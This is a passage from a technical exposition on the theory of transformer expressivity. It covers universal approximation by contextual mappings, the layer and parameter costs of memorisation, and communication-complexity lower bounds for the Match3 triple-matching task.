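The contextual mapping relies on a hard-attention head that returns either the largest or the smallest number in the sequence. The head has a threshold b. For a token with number z, the score of another token with number y is (z − b)y. If z is above b, the largest number gets the highest score. If z is below b, z − b is negative, so the smallest number gets the highest score.

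A layer uses two such heads, with thresholds l − δ/2 and l + δ/2 for some number l, and subtracts the second head's output from the first's. A token whose number is l gets the maximum minus the minimum. For every other token, both heads return the same number, so the difference is zero. The layer multiplies the difference by 1/δ^d and adds it to the token, so only tokens with the number l shift. The network has one such layer for each possible l, in increasing order.

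Take δ = 1/4 and two tokens, 0 and 1/4. In the layer for l = 0, the thresholds are −1/8 and 1/8. The token 0 is above −1/8, so that head returns the maximum, 1/4. It is below 1/8, so the other head returns the minimum, 0. The difference is 1/4, and multiplying by 4 gives a shift of 1. The token 1/4 is above both thresholds, so both heads return 1/4 and it stays where it is. The whole computation looks like this:

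| Layer | Thresholds | Maximum − minimum | Shift | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l = 0 | −1/8, 1/8 | 1/4 − 0 = 1/4 | First token, by 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 1, 0.25 |
| l = 1/4 | 1/8, 3/8 | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 | Second token, by 4 × 3/4 = 3 | 1, 3.25 |
| l = 1/2 | 3/8, 5/8 | 3.25 − 1 = 2.25 | None | 1, 3.25 |
| l = 3/4 | 5/8, 7/8 | 3.25 − 1 = 2.25 | None | 1, 3.25 |
| Last | 0 | | Both, by 64 × 3.25 = 208 | 209, 211.25 |

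The last layer has a single head with threshold 0, so every positive token receives the maximum multiplied by 1/δ^((N+1)d), which is 64 here.

The number 3.25 contains the whole input. For tokens l₁ < l₂, the largest number after the shifts is l₂ + 12(l₂ − l₁). The second term is always a whole number, so the fractional part, 0.25, reveals that l₂ = 1/4. The remaining 3 then shows that the tokens differ by 1/4, so l₁ = 0. All six pairs of different tokens have different results:

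| Tokens | Largest number after the shifts | Final codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/4 | 3.25 | 209, 211.25 |
| 0, 1/2 | 6.5 | 418, 422.5 |
| 0, 3/4 | 9.75 | 627, 633.75 |
| 1/4, 1/2 | 3.5 | 225.25, 227.5 |
| 1/4, 3/4 | 6.75 | 434.25, 438.75 |
| 1/2, 3/4 | 3.75 | 241.5, 243.75 |

The token 0 plays the part of "I" here. Its code is 209, 418 or 627, depending on its neighbour.

With more tokens, each shift makes the shifted token the new maximum, so the next shift depends on it. The last token to move gets a number that depends on all the others, whereas the first token's number depends only on the smallest and largest inputs. The last layer is necessary to make every token's number depend on all the inputs. In the example, the largest numbers of two different pairs differ by at least 1/4, so their final shifts differ by at least 16. Before the final shift, all the numbers are below 16, so codes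 from different pairs cannot coincide.

### Looking up the output

The feed-forward layers then act as a lookup table, replacing each code with the required output. Suppose the function should return 5 and 7 for the tokens 0 and 1/4. One layer adds 5 − 209 = −204 to any token whose code is within 1/8 of 209, and another adds 7 − 211.25 = −204.25 to any token whose code is within 1/8 of 211.25. The reversed input, 1/4 and 0, gives the same codes in reverse order, so the same two layers handle it. The network has one layer for every code, and these layers make up most of its depth.

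The last step is to replace the idealised components with standard ones. For attention, scaling up the scores is enough. In the first shift above, the head with threshold −1/8 gives the token 0 scores of 0 and 1/32. Softmax would turn these into weights of 49.2% and 50.8%, but multiplying the scores by 221 raises the larger weight to 99.9%. Four hidden units with the usual nonlinearity max(0, x) can approximate each of the functions that jump, with a steep ramp in place of each jump. Inputs that land on a ramp still get wrong outputs, but steeper ramps make the affected region as small as necessary. Here the proof again relies on the distance d_p.

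### Repeated tokens

The selective shift fails when tokens repeat. If both tokens are 1/4, the maximum equals the minimum and nothing moves until the last layer, which turns both into 16.25. With three tokens, the sequences a, a, b and a, b, b get the same codes for a and b, because the maximum and minimum do not depend on how many copies of each token there are. The network in the proof does not approximate the function on such inputs. In the example, valid codes lie between 192 and 768, and the network returns zero for anything outside this range. A quarter of the 16 squares have repeated tokens. With δ = 1/1000, the fraction would be one in a thousand, and in general the resulting error in d_p shrinks like δ^(d/p).

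A language model needs to handle repeated tokens, since few paragraphs use every word only once. The positional encodings in the second theorem make this possible by adding 0 to every entry of the first token, 1 to every entry of the second, 2 to every entry of the third and so on. Tokens at different positions then lie in separate ranges, so they can't be equal. For example, the input 1/4, 1/4 becomes 1/4, 5/4. The encodings also give the model the order of the tokens. The rest of the proof works much as before.

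A small distance d_p does not guarantee accuracy on text, because a finite vocabulary gives only isolated points, which have no volume, so errors at those points do not affect d_p. The network built in the proof can still be accurate on every sentence of length N if the cubes are small enough to separate the vocabulary's vectors and no vector lies on the edge of a cube.

Transformers in general can handle repeated tokens. In *Sumformer*, Alberti, Dern and colleagues (2023) prove universal approximation in the supremum distance for permutation-equivariant functions, using a single attention layer with equal weights. A feed-forward network first computes several features of each token, attention adds them up over the sequence, and a second feed-forward network combines each token with the totals. Enough such sums determine every token and how often it occurs. For example, 1 and 4 have the same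 sum as 2 and 3, but their squares add up to 17 instead of 13. In this version the vectors must get longer as N grows.

### Contextual mappings with softmax

Hard attention loses information that softmax keeps. In *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) prove that one layer of hard attention can never be a contextual mapping, but that one softmax head can be, as long as no sequence contains a repeated token. Suppose the tokens are numbers, and a head uses them as both scores and values. Hard attention returns 6 for both the sequence 0, 3, 6 and the sequence 0, 2, 6. Softmax returns 5.84 for the first and 5.91 for the second, because it gives the middle token some weight. With one feed-forward network before it and another after it, a single softmax head is enough for universal approximation in the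 distance d_p.

However, the codes can be extremely close together. The proof's guaranteed gap between them shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the vocabulary size. For the 37,000 tokens of the original translation model, it is smaller than e to the power of −10¹⁸, which no realistic number format could represent. This is a worst-case guarantee, and trained networks may separate their inputs much better. When Kajitsuka and Sato trained a one-layer network with heads of this kind to label the words in a standard dataset, it reached 98.7% accuracy on the training data, though it learned more slowly than networks with three or six layers.

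Later work has kept the idea of a contextual mapping but not the selective shift. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* (2026) builds a contextual mapping from a single softmax head. *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and Lin, 2025) identifies a more general property, the ability to keep tokens distinguishable, as a fundamental requirement for universal approximation with many kinds of attention. Its proof does not construct a network.

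The proof by Yun and colleagues uses attention to gather the context and feed-forward steps to produce the values, but the feed-forward steps aren't necessary. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* that two attention layers with linear maps are enough, since attention can itself approximate the usual nonlinearity. According to *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025), even one layer with one head is enough.

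### The same question in floating-point arithmetic

All these theorems assume exact real numbers. Park, Park and Hwang (2026) study Transformers that round every operation as a computer does, in *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers*. Inputs then lie on a finite grid, so the question is whether a network can compute a function exactly. With a q-bit mantissa, Transformers can represent every permutation-equivariant function on up to 6 × 2^q − 2 tokens, but not every such function on 9 × 2^q tokens or more. For bfloat16, which has q = 7, these limits are 766 and 1,152 tokens.

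The cause is again repeated tokens. If a computer adds up ones in bfloat16, the total stops at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. Attention can therefore produce the same output for different numbers of copies of a token. The proof assumes that the network adds its terms one at a time in the same format, so hardware that keeps running totals at higher precision would not have these exact limits.

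Because of rounding, the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms, so a network without positional encodings can tell some reorderings apart, although never a swap of the first two tokens. Adding a positional encoding can erase information. In the common 16-bit format with a 10-bit mantissa, 0.3 + 1000 and 0.6 + 1000 both round to 1000.5. Park and colleagues show that storing the position in a separate entry of the vector avoids this loss.

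### Do trained models compute contextual mappings?

Yun and colleagues doubt that real models, with their fixed depth, compute exact contextual mappings. To test how much such mappings matter, they replaced attention in a 12-layer BERT model with simpler ways of mixing tokens and trained each version on text. They then measured accuracy on MNLI, a task in which the model must decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither.

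| How tokens exchange information | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 66% |
| Fixed learned mixture of positions | 72.3% |
| Convolution (mixing nearby tokens) | 73% |
| Attention | 78.2% |

The learned mixture and the convolution are not contextual mappings in the strict sense, yet they scored within six points of attention. In another experiment, replacing only the first one or two attention layers with convolutions improved the model. The versions differed in size, from 88 to 110 million parameters, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of contextual mappings, but it does suggest that this task rarely requires a different code for every possible context.

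### How this differs from Turing completeness

Yun and colleagues note that neither universal approximation nor Turing completeness implies the other. Their theorems cover real-valued functions on sequences of one fixed length N, computed in a single pass, whereas the theorem by Pérez and colleagues covers one network that processes strings of every length in as many passes as necessary.

Universal approximation does not imply Turing completeness because each input length has its own network, and there may be no algorithm for finding these networks. Like unrestricted circuits, such a family of networks can store the answers to the halting problem, which no Turing machine can solve.

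The Turing completeness theorem of Pérez and colleagues does not cover the approximation of continuous functions. A simulation of a Turing machine only has to work for a finite set of symbols, and the hard attention they use can change its output abruptly when an input number changes slightly.

*Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* (Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré, 2024) proves that, for a given accuracy, a single network can also approximate a function on contexts of any length. The network has a fixed number of heads and vectors of fixed length, but the proof does not bound the size of its feed-forward steps. The proof treats the context as a probability distribution over tokens and requires the target function to vary continuously with that distribution. Repeating the whole context therefore cannot change the function's output, and changing one token among a million must have little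 effect on the output for any other token. This excludes parity, which a Turing machine computes easily.

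## Why the standard approximation uses exponentially many layers

The construction by Yun and colleagues rounds the input, gives every token a code for its context and looks up the output for each code. All the layers have the same small size, so the construction can handle longer inputs or smaller tolerances only by adding layers.

### Counting the layers

For N tokens of d numbers each and cubes with sides of length δ, the three stages need the following numbers of layers:

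- rounding: d/δ + d
- attention: (1/δ)^d + 1
- lookup: on the order of N(1/δ)^(dN)/N!

The numbers of layers for rounding and attention do not depend on N, but the lookup needs one layer for every code. There are (1/δ)^(dN) cubes, and each sequence has N codes. By symmetry, the N! reorderings of a sequence share the same codes, so the lookup needs about N(1/δ)^(dN)/N! layers.

Take ten tokens of two numbers each, rounded to one decimal place, so N = 10, d = 2 and δ = 0.1.

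| Stage | Layers | Layers if δ is halved |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 22 | 42 |
| Attention | 101 | 401 |
| Lookup | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 2.9 × 10²⁰ |

The formula slightly overstates the size of the lookup because it counts sequences with repeated tokens. There are 100 possible tokens and about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose ten different ones, which gives 1.7 × 10¹⁴ codes. For functions that are not permutation equivariant, the saving from symmetry disappears and the lookup needs about N(1/δ)^(dN) = 10²¹ layers. An eleventh token would then multiply the number of layers by 110, compared with 10 in the symmetric case.

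Nearly all of the network's depth comes from layers that work on each token separately, not from attention. After 101 attention layers, every token has its code. The remaining 280 trillion layers are needed because the target can be an arbitrary table and each narrow layer stores one entry.

Shortening the attention stage therefore barely reduces the total number of layers. *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* replaces the whole attention stage with a single softmax layer. It approximates Hölder functions, whose output changes by at most a constant times the α-th power of the change in the input, with α between 0 and 1. An error of ε then requires cubes with sides of about ε^(1/α). The construction still needs on the order of ε^(−dN/α) layers, nearly all of them for the lookup.

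### What the optimality claim covers

Yun and colleagues call their construction optimal "in the order of parameters". They argue that a continuous function with no further smoothness can have unrelated values on different cubes, so a network that approximates it by a constant on each cube has to store all these values. Each layer has on the order of d parameters, so the total matches the number of values. A residual network that treats the input as one long vector and ignores symmetry would need N! times as many parameters, a factor of 3.6 million in the example.

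Each token's code triggers only one lookup layer, so the layers are independent of each other. A single feed-forward layer with four hidden units per code could replace them all, so the exponential number of layers is not a lower bound on depth. In the example, this layer would have about 10¹⁵ hidden units and roughly as many parameters as the layers it replaces.

The argument also assumes that each parameter stores only one value. If a weight can have any number of digits, this is false.

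### Many values in one weight

After rounding, the lookup is a memorisation problem, because the network has to return the right label for every token in a finite list of sequences. *Provable Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kim, Kim and Mozafari, 2023) proves that a Transformer can memorise S sequences of N tokens with about d + N + √(NS) parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. The result requires that the tokens not be too close together, which holds for rounded inputs.

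The saving comes from packing many labels into one number. Suppose tokens with the codes 12, 15, 18 and 19 need the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1. The network stores two numbers, 12151819 and 1011, instead of eight. For a token with code 18, it reads the first number two digits at a time, finds a match at the third pair and returns the third label, 1. The network divides K codes into about √K groups of √K codes each. It needs about √K layers to find the right group and about √K more to read through it.

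In the example, K is 2.8 × 10¹⁴ and its square root is about 17 million. The number of parameters falls from hundreds of trillions to tens of millions, but each weight may need about 17 million bits, or five million decimal digits. In total, the weights take up about as many bits as there are values to store.

No construction can do much better than that. If every one of K labels can be 0 or 1, there are 2^K possible tables, and a network needs at least K bits to have a different setting for each. The exponential cost for arbitrary functions is therefore unavoidable when measured in bits, but a network can pay it in depth, width or precision. Kim and colleagues give versions with different balances. For the example, again without constants and logarithmic factors, they come to:

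| Construction | Layers | Width | Bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Constant | Over 100 |
| Kim and colleagues, fewest parameters | 1.7 × 10⁷ | Constant | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Kim and colleagues, shorter weights | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | Constant | 1,000 |
| Kim and colleagues, shorter weights and wide layers | 1,000 | 2.8 × 10⁸ | 1,000 |

The first row needs more than 100 bits per weight because the codes in that construction can have more than 40 digits.

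Real networks have fixed precision, so the number of parameters should grow in proportion to the data. Kim and colleagues trained six-layer encoders of different widths on up to 14,000 examples of a word-labelling task and up to 50,000 of a sentence-pair task. The size of the smallest model that memorised each set almost perfectly grew about linearly with the number of examples. The square-root law appeared only as a slight curve for small sets, and they suspect that the fixed depth and precision are the reason.

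Memorisation results also confirm that attention accounts for little of the size a Transformer needs. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) shows that about √S parameters are enough to memorise one label for each of S sequences, almost regardless of their length. Attention only has to take a plain average, because S sequences can always be told apart by how often they contain tokens from some set of at most S tokens. Labelling every token in sequences of length N raises the requirement to about √(NS). The extra factor of √N comes from the feed-forward layers, which have N times as many labels to store.

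For hard attention, Kajitsuka and Sato prove that about √(NS) parameters are also necessary. For softmax this is an open question, but *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers* proves a weaker lower bound, that at least on the order of ε^(−dN/(4α)) layers are necessary. With α = 1, ε = 0.1 and dN = 20, this gives 10⁵ layers, while the paper's own construction uses 10²⁰, so the true requirement could be anywhere between the two. The lower bound must depend on a limit on width, since wide networks can approximate the same functions with far fewer layers.

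### One attention layer

Kajitsuka and Sato's earlier single-head construction is an extreme case of exchanging depth for width. It uses about 2dNS weights to memorise S sequences with one wide feed-forward layer after the attention. In the example, that is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ weights, so the table is no smaller.

*Universal Approximation Theorem for a Single-Layer Transformer* (Gumaan, 2025) claims the stronger result that one attention layer with enough heads can keep the maximum error over the whole domain below any given tolerance. The proof does not work. It divides the domain into small regions and assigns each region a head that responds strongly to inputs inside it and weakly to all others. To build each head, it separates the region from the rest of the domain with a hyperplane, which is impossible when other regions surround it. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, no linear function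 is larger on the middle third than on both outer thirds. The proof also assumes that a head can output almost nothing for inputs outside its region, but softmax weights always sum to one, so low scores do not make a head's output small.

The conclusion still holds if the vectors are allowed to grow with the input. *The Effect of Attention Head Count on Transformer Approximation* (Yu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple construction with one head. The embedding writes each token into its own slot of a vector with dN entries, with zeros elsewhere. Averaging these vectors gives the entire sequence divided by N, and a large enough feed-forward network can compute any continuous function of that. If each token also keeps a record of its position, the network can produce a different output for each one. Attention only collects the input here, and a context of a million tokens would need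 vectors with at least a million entries.

### Smooth targets

The counting argument assumes that a function's values on neighbouring cubes can be almost unrelated, which is not true of smooth functions. *Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (Lai and Sun, 2026) considers functions with s continuous derivatives, the last of which is Hölder with exponent λ, and defines the smoothness as γ = s + λ. Its approximation uses N attention layers and on the order of ε^(−dN/γ) parameters, nearly all of them in the last feed-forward network, whose depth grows only with log(1/ε). Unlike the theorem by Yun and colleagues, the result also covers the largest error at any input, but this requires a bigger network.

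Smoothness lowers the exponent but raises the constants. The number of heads contains a factor that counts the terms of a polynomial of degree s in dN variables. For ten tokens of two numbers each, ε = 0.1 and the average-error version of the theorem, the requirements are:

| Smoothness γ | Width of the last network, order of | Heads in the first attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10²⁰ | 7 |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | 147 |
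| 5 | 10⁴ | 74,382 |
| 10 | 10² | 70 million |

The widths leave out constants that also grow with s, so those in the last rows are too small. Controlling the largest error multiplies the number of heads by a further 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. For a fixed degree of smoothness, the exponent still grows in proportion to the length of the input.

The same exponent limits learning from data. Lai and Sun show that the squared error of a Transformer fitted to m noisy examples falls as m^(−2γ/(2γ+dN)), up to logarithmic factors, and that no other method achieves a better rate for this whole class of functions. With γ = 2 and dN = 20, the rate is m^(−1/6), so reducing the squared error by a factor of ten takes a million times as many examples. A deeper or wider network would not improve this rate. Any model that learns a function of many tokens from a realistic amount of data must rely on structure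 beyond smoothness.

### Structured targets

One kind of structure concerns how tokens interact. Jiang and Li (2023), in *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, prove that every continuous function on sequences of a fixed length, with positions marked, has the form

H_t(x) = F(Σ_s w_ts f(x_s)),

where the weights w_ts are the softmax of scores ρ(x_t, x_s). This looks like one attention head between two feed-forward networks, except that F, f and ρ can be any continuous functions. A real head computes its scores as dot products of vectors of length m, so it can only approximate ρ.

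How well an attention head can approximate ρ depends on how quickly the singular values of ρ decrease. Like a matrix, ρ has a singular value decomposition, a sum of products σₖφₖ(u)ψₖ(v) with decreasing weights σₖ. A head of dimension m can reproduce the first m products. If σₖ falls at least as fast as k^(−a), the squares of the remaining weights sum to at most about m^(−(2a−1)), which appears in the error bound. For a = 2, doubling m reduces this part of the bound by a factor of eight. The score ρ(u, v) = uv is a single product, so m = 1 suffices. A score that is high only when u and v are almost equal has many singular values of similar size and needs a much larger m.

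N does not appear in these exponents, and the network has only one attention layer. This doesn't contradict the counting argument, because Jiang and Li measure the complexity of F, f and ρ separately and include it in the bound as a constant. For an arbitrary table, that constant can be extremely large. The theorem is informative for functions with simple components.

Takakura and Suzuki (2023) obtained approximation rates even for sequences of infinite length. According to Lai and Sun, the 2023 result assumes a target function whose smoothness differs by direction. If the function varies very slowly with most of its inputs, a network can largely ignore them, so its size need not grow with the sequence length. Kajitsuka and Sato note that the construction has only one layer but needs a great many large heads to flatten the sequence into a single vector.

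### When attention is the bottleneck

So far the lookup has required nearly all of the resources, but attention can require most of them when there are too few heads. Yu and colleagues study functions that combine D separate minima, each taken over at least a quarter of the sequence. The sum of the largest and smallest numbers in a list is an example with D = 2, since the maximum is the negative of the minimum of the negated numbers. Such functions can approximate any continuous function from sequences to a single output if D is large enough.

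With D heads, each head can find one of the minima. A head dimension of 2 is then enough, and the number of parameters grows as a power of 1/ε that does not depend on N. With H heads, where H is less than D, a single-layer network needs at least on the order of ε^(−k) parameters, where

k = (N/4 − H − D + 1)/((m + 1)H + 1) − 1.

For the largest plus the smallest of 1,000 numbers, one head with m = 2 gives k = 61. With m = 64, k is only 2.8 for 1,000 numbers and negative for 100, where the bound gives no information. The difficulty arises because a head passes on only m numbers, whatever the length of the input. Some sequences with clearly different answers then have almost identical averages, so the feed-forward network has to magnify the tiny differences between them.

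This lower bound also assumes that no weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. Larger weights could magnify the differences without a larger network, so the result is compatible with universal approximation by a single head.

Yu and colleagues trained one-layer networks to add up four maxima over lists of 8 to 128 vectors. With fewer than four heads, the error grew with the length of the list. With four, it fell to around one millionth and no longer grew with length. A two-layer model on a text retrieval task showed a similar change at about 12 heads, and a four-layer image classifier at about 10. Nobody knows the true D for these two tasks, so they support the theory less directly. Yu and colleagues conjecture that in deeper networks the total number of heads across all layers has to reach D, but have not proved it.

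### A failure that more layers cannot repair

All these estimates assume that some network of the given type can approximate the target. With relative positional encodings, this can be impossible at any depth, as Luo and colleagues showed with a counterexample whose input tokens are all identical. The counterexample also applies to rotary encodings, because they change only the attention scores, and to networks that mask later tokens.

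The network fails because it averages identical values, which discards the information about absolute position that the attention weights can contain. The weights can contain this information because the first token has no neighbours on its left and the last has none on its right. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) is therefore not quite right to attribute the failure to translation invariance, which means that the network cannot determine a token's absolute position.

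A start marker with a different value avoids this failure. If the scores fall with distance, tokens further from the marker give it less weight, so their averages differ and a feed-forward step can distinguish the positions. Many language models put such a marker at the beginning of their input. The counterexample rules out universality over all continuous inputs, but it does not apply to sequences that always begin with a distinct token.

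## Finding pairs and triples with one attention layer

The approximation theorems allow enormous networks, so they reveal little about which functions a small one can compute. Sanford and colleagues study that question with two tasks on lists of integers, one about pairs and one about triples.

### Two matching tasks

The input is a list of N integers x₁, …, x_N, with a modulus M that grows no faster than some power of N. Both tasks require a yes-or-no answer for every token:

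- Match2: the answer for token i is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ = 0 (mod M) for some j.
- Match3: the answer for token i is 1 if xᵢ + xⱼ + xₖ = 0 (mod M) for some j and k.

"Mod M" means that only the remainder after division by M matters, so for M = 10 the sums 10 and 20 both count as zero. For the list 3, 7, 4, 8, the Match2 answers are 1, 1, 0, 0, because 3 + 7 = 10 and neither 4 nor 8 forms a multiple of 10 when added to any number in the list.

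The tasks are one-dimensional in that each token is a single integer, but this does not restrict the embedding dimension m. A feed-forward step before the attention step can turn each integer into a longer vector, and the heads compare these vectors.

The definitions allow j and k to be equal to each other or to i. In the example, the Match3 answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, although no three different tokens sum to a multiple of 10. The matches, 3 + 3 + 4 = 10 and 4 + 8 + 8 = 20, each use a token twice. A zero always matches itself, since 0 + 0 + 0 = 0. In *Strassen Attention*, Kozachinskiy, Urrutia and colleagues (2025) therefore exclude zero from the inputs to Match3, and this matters for the proof of the main bound.

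### One head is enough for pairs

The Match2 solution places the integers on a circle. An integer x becomes the angle θ = 2πx/M, so two integers sum to zero modulo M exactly when their angles add up to a whole number of turns. The cosine of the combined angle is then 1, its largest possible value. An attention score has to be a dot product of one vector that depends on token i and another that depends on token j, and the cosine of a sum has this form:

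cos(θᵢ + θⱼ) = cos θᵢ cos θⱼ − sin θᵢ sin θⱼ

Token i has the query c(cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ, 1) and token j has the key (cos θⱼ, −sin θⱼ, 0), so their score is c cos(θᵢ + θⱼ). The large constant c sharpens the softmax.

Good scores are not enough by themselves, because softmax weights always sum to one, and a token without a partner would put its weight on whichever tokens came closest. Sanford and colleagues therefore append a blank token with the key (0, 0, 1). Its score is always c, the same as for a perfect match. The blank token has the value 0 and every other token the value 1, so the head's output is the share of the weight that does not go to the blank. For M = 10 and c = 30, the head computes:

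| Token | Cosines against 3, 7, 4, 8 | Cosine-scale score of the blank | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.81, 1, −0.31, 0.81 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 7 | 1, −0.81, 0.81, −1 | 1 | 0.501 |
| 4 | −0.31, 0.81, 0.31, 0.31 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 8 | 0.81, −1, 0.31, −0.81 | 1 | 0.003 |

For token 3, the partner 7 and the blank tie for the highest score, so each gets about half the weight. Token 4 has no partner, so nearly all its weight goes to the blank. More partners would only raise the output, to 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. The final feed-forward step must return 1 for anything above 1/3 and 0 for anything below 1/6, which takes two hidden units. The sharpening is essential because with c = 1 the outputs for tokens 3 and 4 would be nearly equal, at 0.69 and 0.68.

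The hardest case to exclude is a sum that misses a multiple of M by one. Its cosine is about 1 − 20/M², so Sanford and colleagues set c to M² ln(6N) and use a number of bits proportional to log M. For M = 1,000,000, the cosine is 2 × 10⁻¹¹ below 1, a difference that first appears at about the 36th binary place. One head with m = 3 is enough for a list of any length. If each token is a vector of d integers that must all match, the same construction works with m proportional to d.

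### The cost of comparing two sets

The attention score for two tokens cannot depend on a third. This suggests that triples are harder to detect than pairs, but does not prove it, because the feed-forward step after the attention can be any function. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits two people must exchange to compute something when each has only half the input.

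In the set disjointness problem, Alice has one subset of {1, …, n} and Bob has another, and they want to know whether the sets share an element. They exchange single bits according to rules fixed in advance. Alice could send her whole set using n bits, one for each number from 1 to n. Every deterministic method needs at least n bits in the worst case, a bound that Sanford and colleagues credit to a 1979 paper by Andrew Yao.

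This follows from the 2ⁿ cases in which Bob's set is the complement of Alice's, where the right answer is always "disjoint". If the exchange used fewer than n bits, two of these cases would produce the same sequence of bits. For n = 3, they could be Alice {1, 2} with Bob {3}, and Alice {1, 3} with Bob {2}. Each person's next bit depends only on their own set and the bits so far, so Alice {1, 2} with Bob {2} would also produce that sequence, and they would wrongly conclude that their sets are disjoint. The same error would arise for any two cases that shared a sequence, because Alice's set in at least one of them overlaps Bob's set in the other.

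### Hiding two sets in a list of integers

The next step is to write the two sets into a list so that the Match3 answer for the first token depends on whether they overlap. Sanford and colleagues' published proof gives the first token the value 0. Under their definition a zero matches itself, so the answer is always 1, whether or not the sets overlap.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues fix this problem by choosing the numbers as follows. Let N be odd, M = 2N − 2 and n = (N − 1)/2. The first token is always 1. The next n tokens belong to Alice, who writes 2i in her i-th place if i is in her set and 1 otherwise. The last n belong to Bob, who writes M − 1 − 2i in his i-th place if i is in his set and 1 otherwise. If i is in both sets, the first token forms a triple with Alice's and Bob's i-th tokens, because 1 + 2i + (M − 1 − 2i) = M.

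With nine tokens, M is 16 and the sets contain numbers from 1 to 4. If Alice has {1, 3} and Bob has {2, 3}, the list is

1, 2, 1, 6, 1, 1, 11, 9, 1

and the first token matches through 1 + 6 + 9 = 16. If Bob has {2, 4} instead, his half is 1, 11, 1, 7 and the first token has no match.

For lists of more than three tokens, a match can occur only if Alice and Bob share an element. M is even, so 1 plus two other numbers can be a multiple of M only if exactly one of the two is even. The only even numbers in the list are the 2i that Alice writes for her elements, and the only number that completes such a triple is M − 1 − 2i, which Bob writes for the same element. The parity argument also rules out triples made of the first token and one other token used twice. These lists are valid inputs under the original definition too, so the flaw is in the printed proof, and the bound still holds for this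 modulus.

### An attention layer as a protocol

Suppose a one-layer Transformer computes Match3. Alice and Bob both know its weights, and they can solve set disjointness by jointly computing its output for the first token.

Each head's output is a fraction, with the values weighted by the exponentials of their scores in the numerator and the sum of those exponentials in the denominator. The first token is always 1, so both people know its query, and each can compute the exponentials and values for their own half of the list. They then proceed as follows, for every head:

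1. Alice sends the logarithm of her part of the denominator.
2. Bob adds his part and sends back the logarithm of the total.
3. Alice divides her part of the numerator by this total and sends the result, which consists of m numbers.
4. Bob adds his own part, which completes the head's output.

For example, if Alice's exponentials in one head with m = 1 sum to 3 and her weighted values to 5, while Bob's sum to 2 and 4, Alice sends the logarithm of 3, and Bob adds his 2 and returns the logarithm of 5. Alice divides her weighted sum by this total and sends 5/5 = 1, and Bob adds 4/5 to get 1.8. These sums leave out the first token's contribution, which both people can compute. Once Bob has the output of every head, he adds them up and applies the feed-forward step to determine whether the sets overlap. The feed-forward step needs no communication, however complicated it is.

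Sanford and colleagues allow on the order of p log log N bits for each number, so that rounding does not make the result wrong. The exchange then takes on the order of mpH log log N bits. Since set disjointness needs at least (N − 1)/2 bits, mpH must be at least of order N/log log N. The double logarithm is about 3.3 for a thousand tokens and 4.3 for a million, so the lower bound on mpH grows about 770 times when the list becomes a thousand times as long. The theorem does not specify the constant factor.

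This argument does not work for Match2, because the first token has only one possible partner, −x₁ modulo M, so Alice can check her half for it and send a single bit. In Match3, Alice may have one member of the pair and Bob the other, and neither can tell from their own half which numbers matter.

The bound applies to the worst case. For N = 1,000 and M = 1,998, a random list has about 500,000 pairs, or about 250 for each possible remainder, so practically every token belongs to a triple and a network that always answers 1 would almost always be right. Kozachinskiy and colleagues therefore selected lists with widely varying shares of matching tokens for their experiments on Match3. The lists in the proof are also special in that a second layer would be enough to solve them.

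### The same method on other tasks

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Token Interactions via Quantum Attention*, extend the bound from triples to groups of any fixed size k of at least three. From this they conclude that one small attention layer also cannot represent a different family of functions, the products of k chosen entries in a sequence of +1s and −1s. This conclusion does not follow from the bound, and it is false when the feed-forward step can be any function, which the Match3 bound allows. One head can average the k chosen entries, and the feed-forward step can look up the product from that average, as in the eight-bit parity example.

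Graph tasks suit the method better. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses a simpler problem. Alice has a string of bits, Bob has the number of one position and must find the bit there, and only Alice may send a message. She must send about as many bits as the string has. A one-layer Transformer that can name the only child of a vertex, in any graph with a given number of edges, must therefore have a size at least proportional to that number. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) adapts the set disjointness protocol to graph inputs. Alice and Bob compare sets with n² possible elements, and their exchange covers the outputs of n tokens, so the one-layer bound on mpH is of order n.

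### A bound that survives infinite precision

All these proofs rely on counting bits, so they fail when the network's numbers can have any number of digits, because Alice could send her entire set as the digits of one number. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, found a proof technique that avoids this problem, and Kozachinskiy and colleagues developed it into a general method that also covers Match3.

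The method replaces bits with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how varied a collection of yes-or-no functions is. A collection shatters a set of inputs if every possible pattern of answers on those inputs comes from some function in the collection. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the collection shatters.

To apply this to a single task, we split the input positions into two groups and make a table. The table has a row for every way to fill the first group, a column for every way to fill the second, and the right answer in each cell. Each column is then a yes-or-no function on the rows. The split VC dimension of the task is the largest VC dimension of this set of columns over all splits.

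The nine-token lists from above show how this works. Take the four rows in which Alice's set has a single element:

| Alice's half | Bob's half 1, 11, 9, 1 | Bob's half 13, 1, 1, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 4, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 6, 1 | 1 | 0 |
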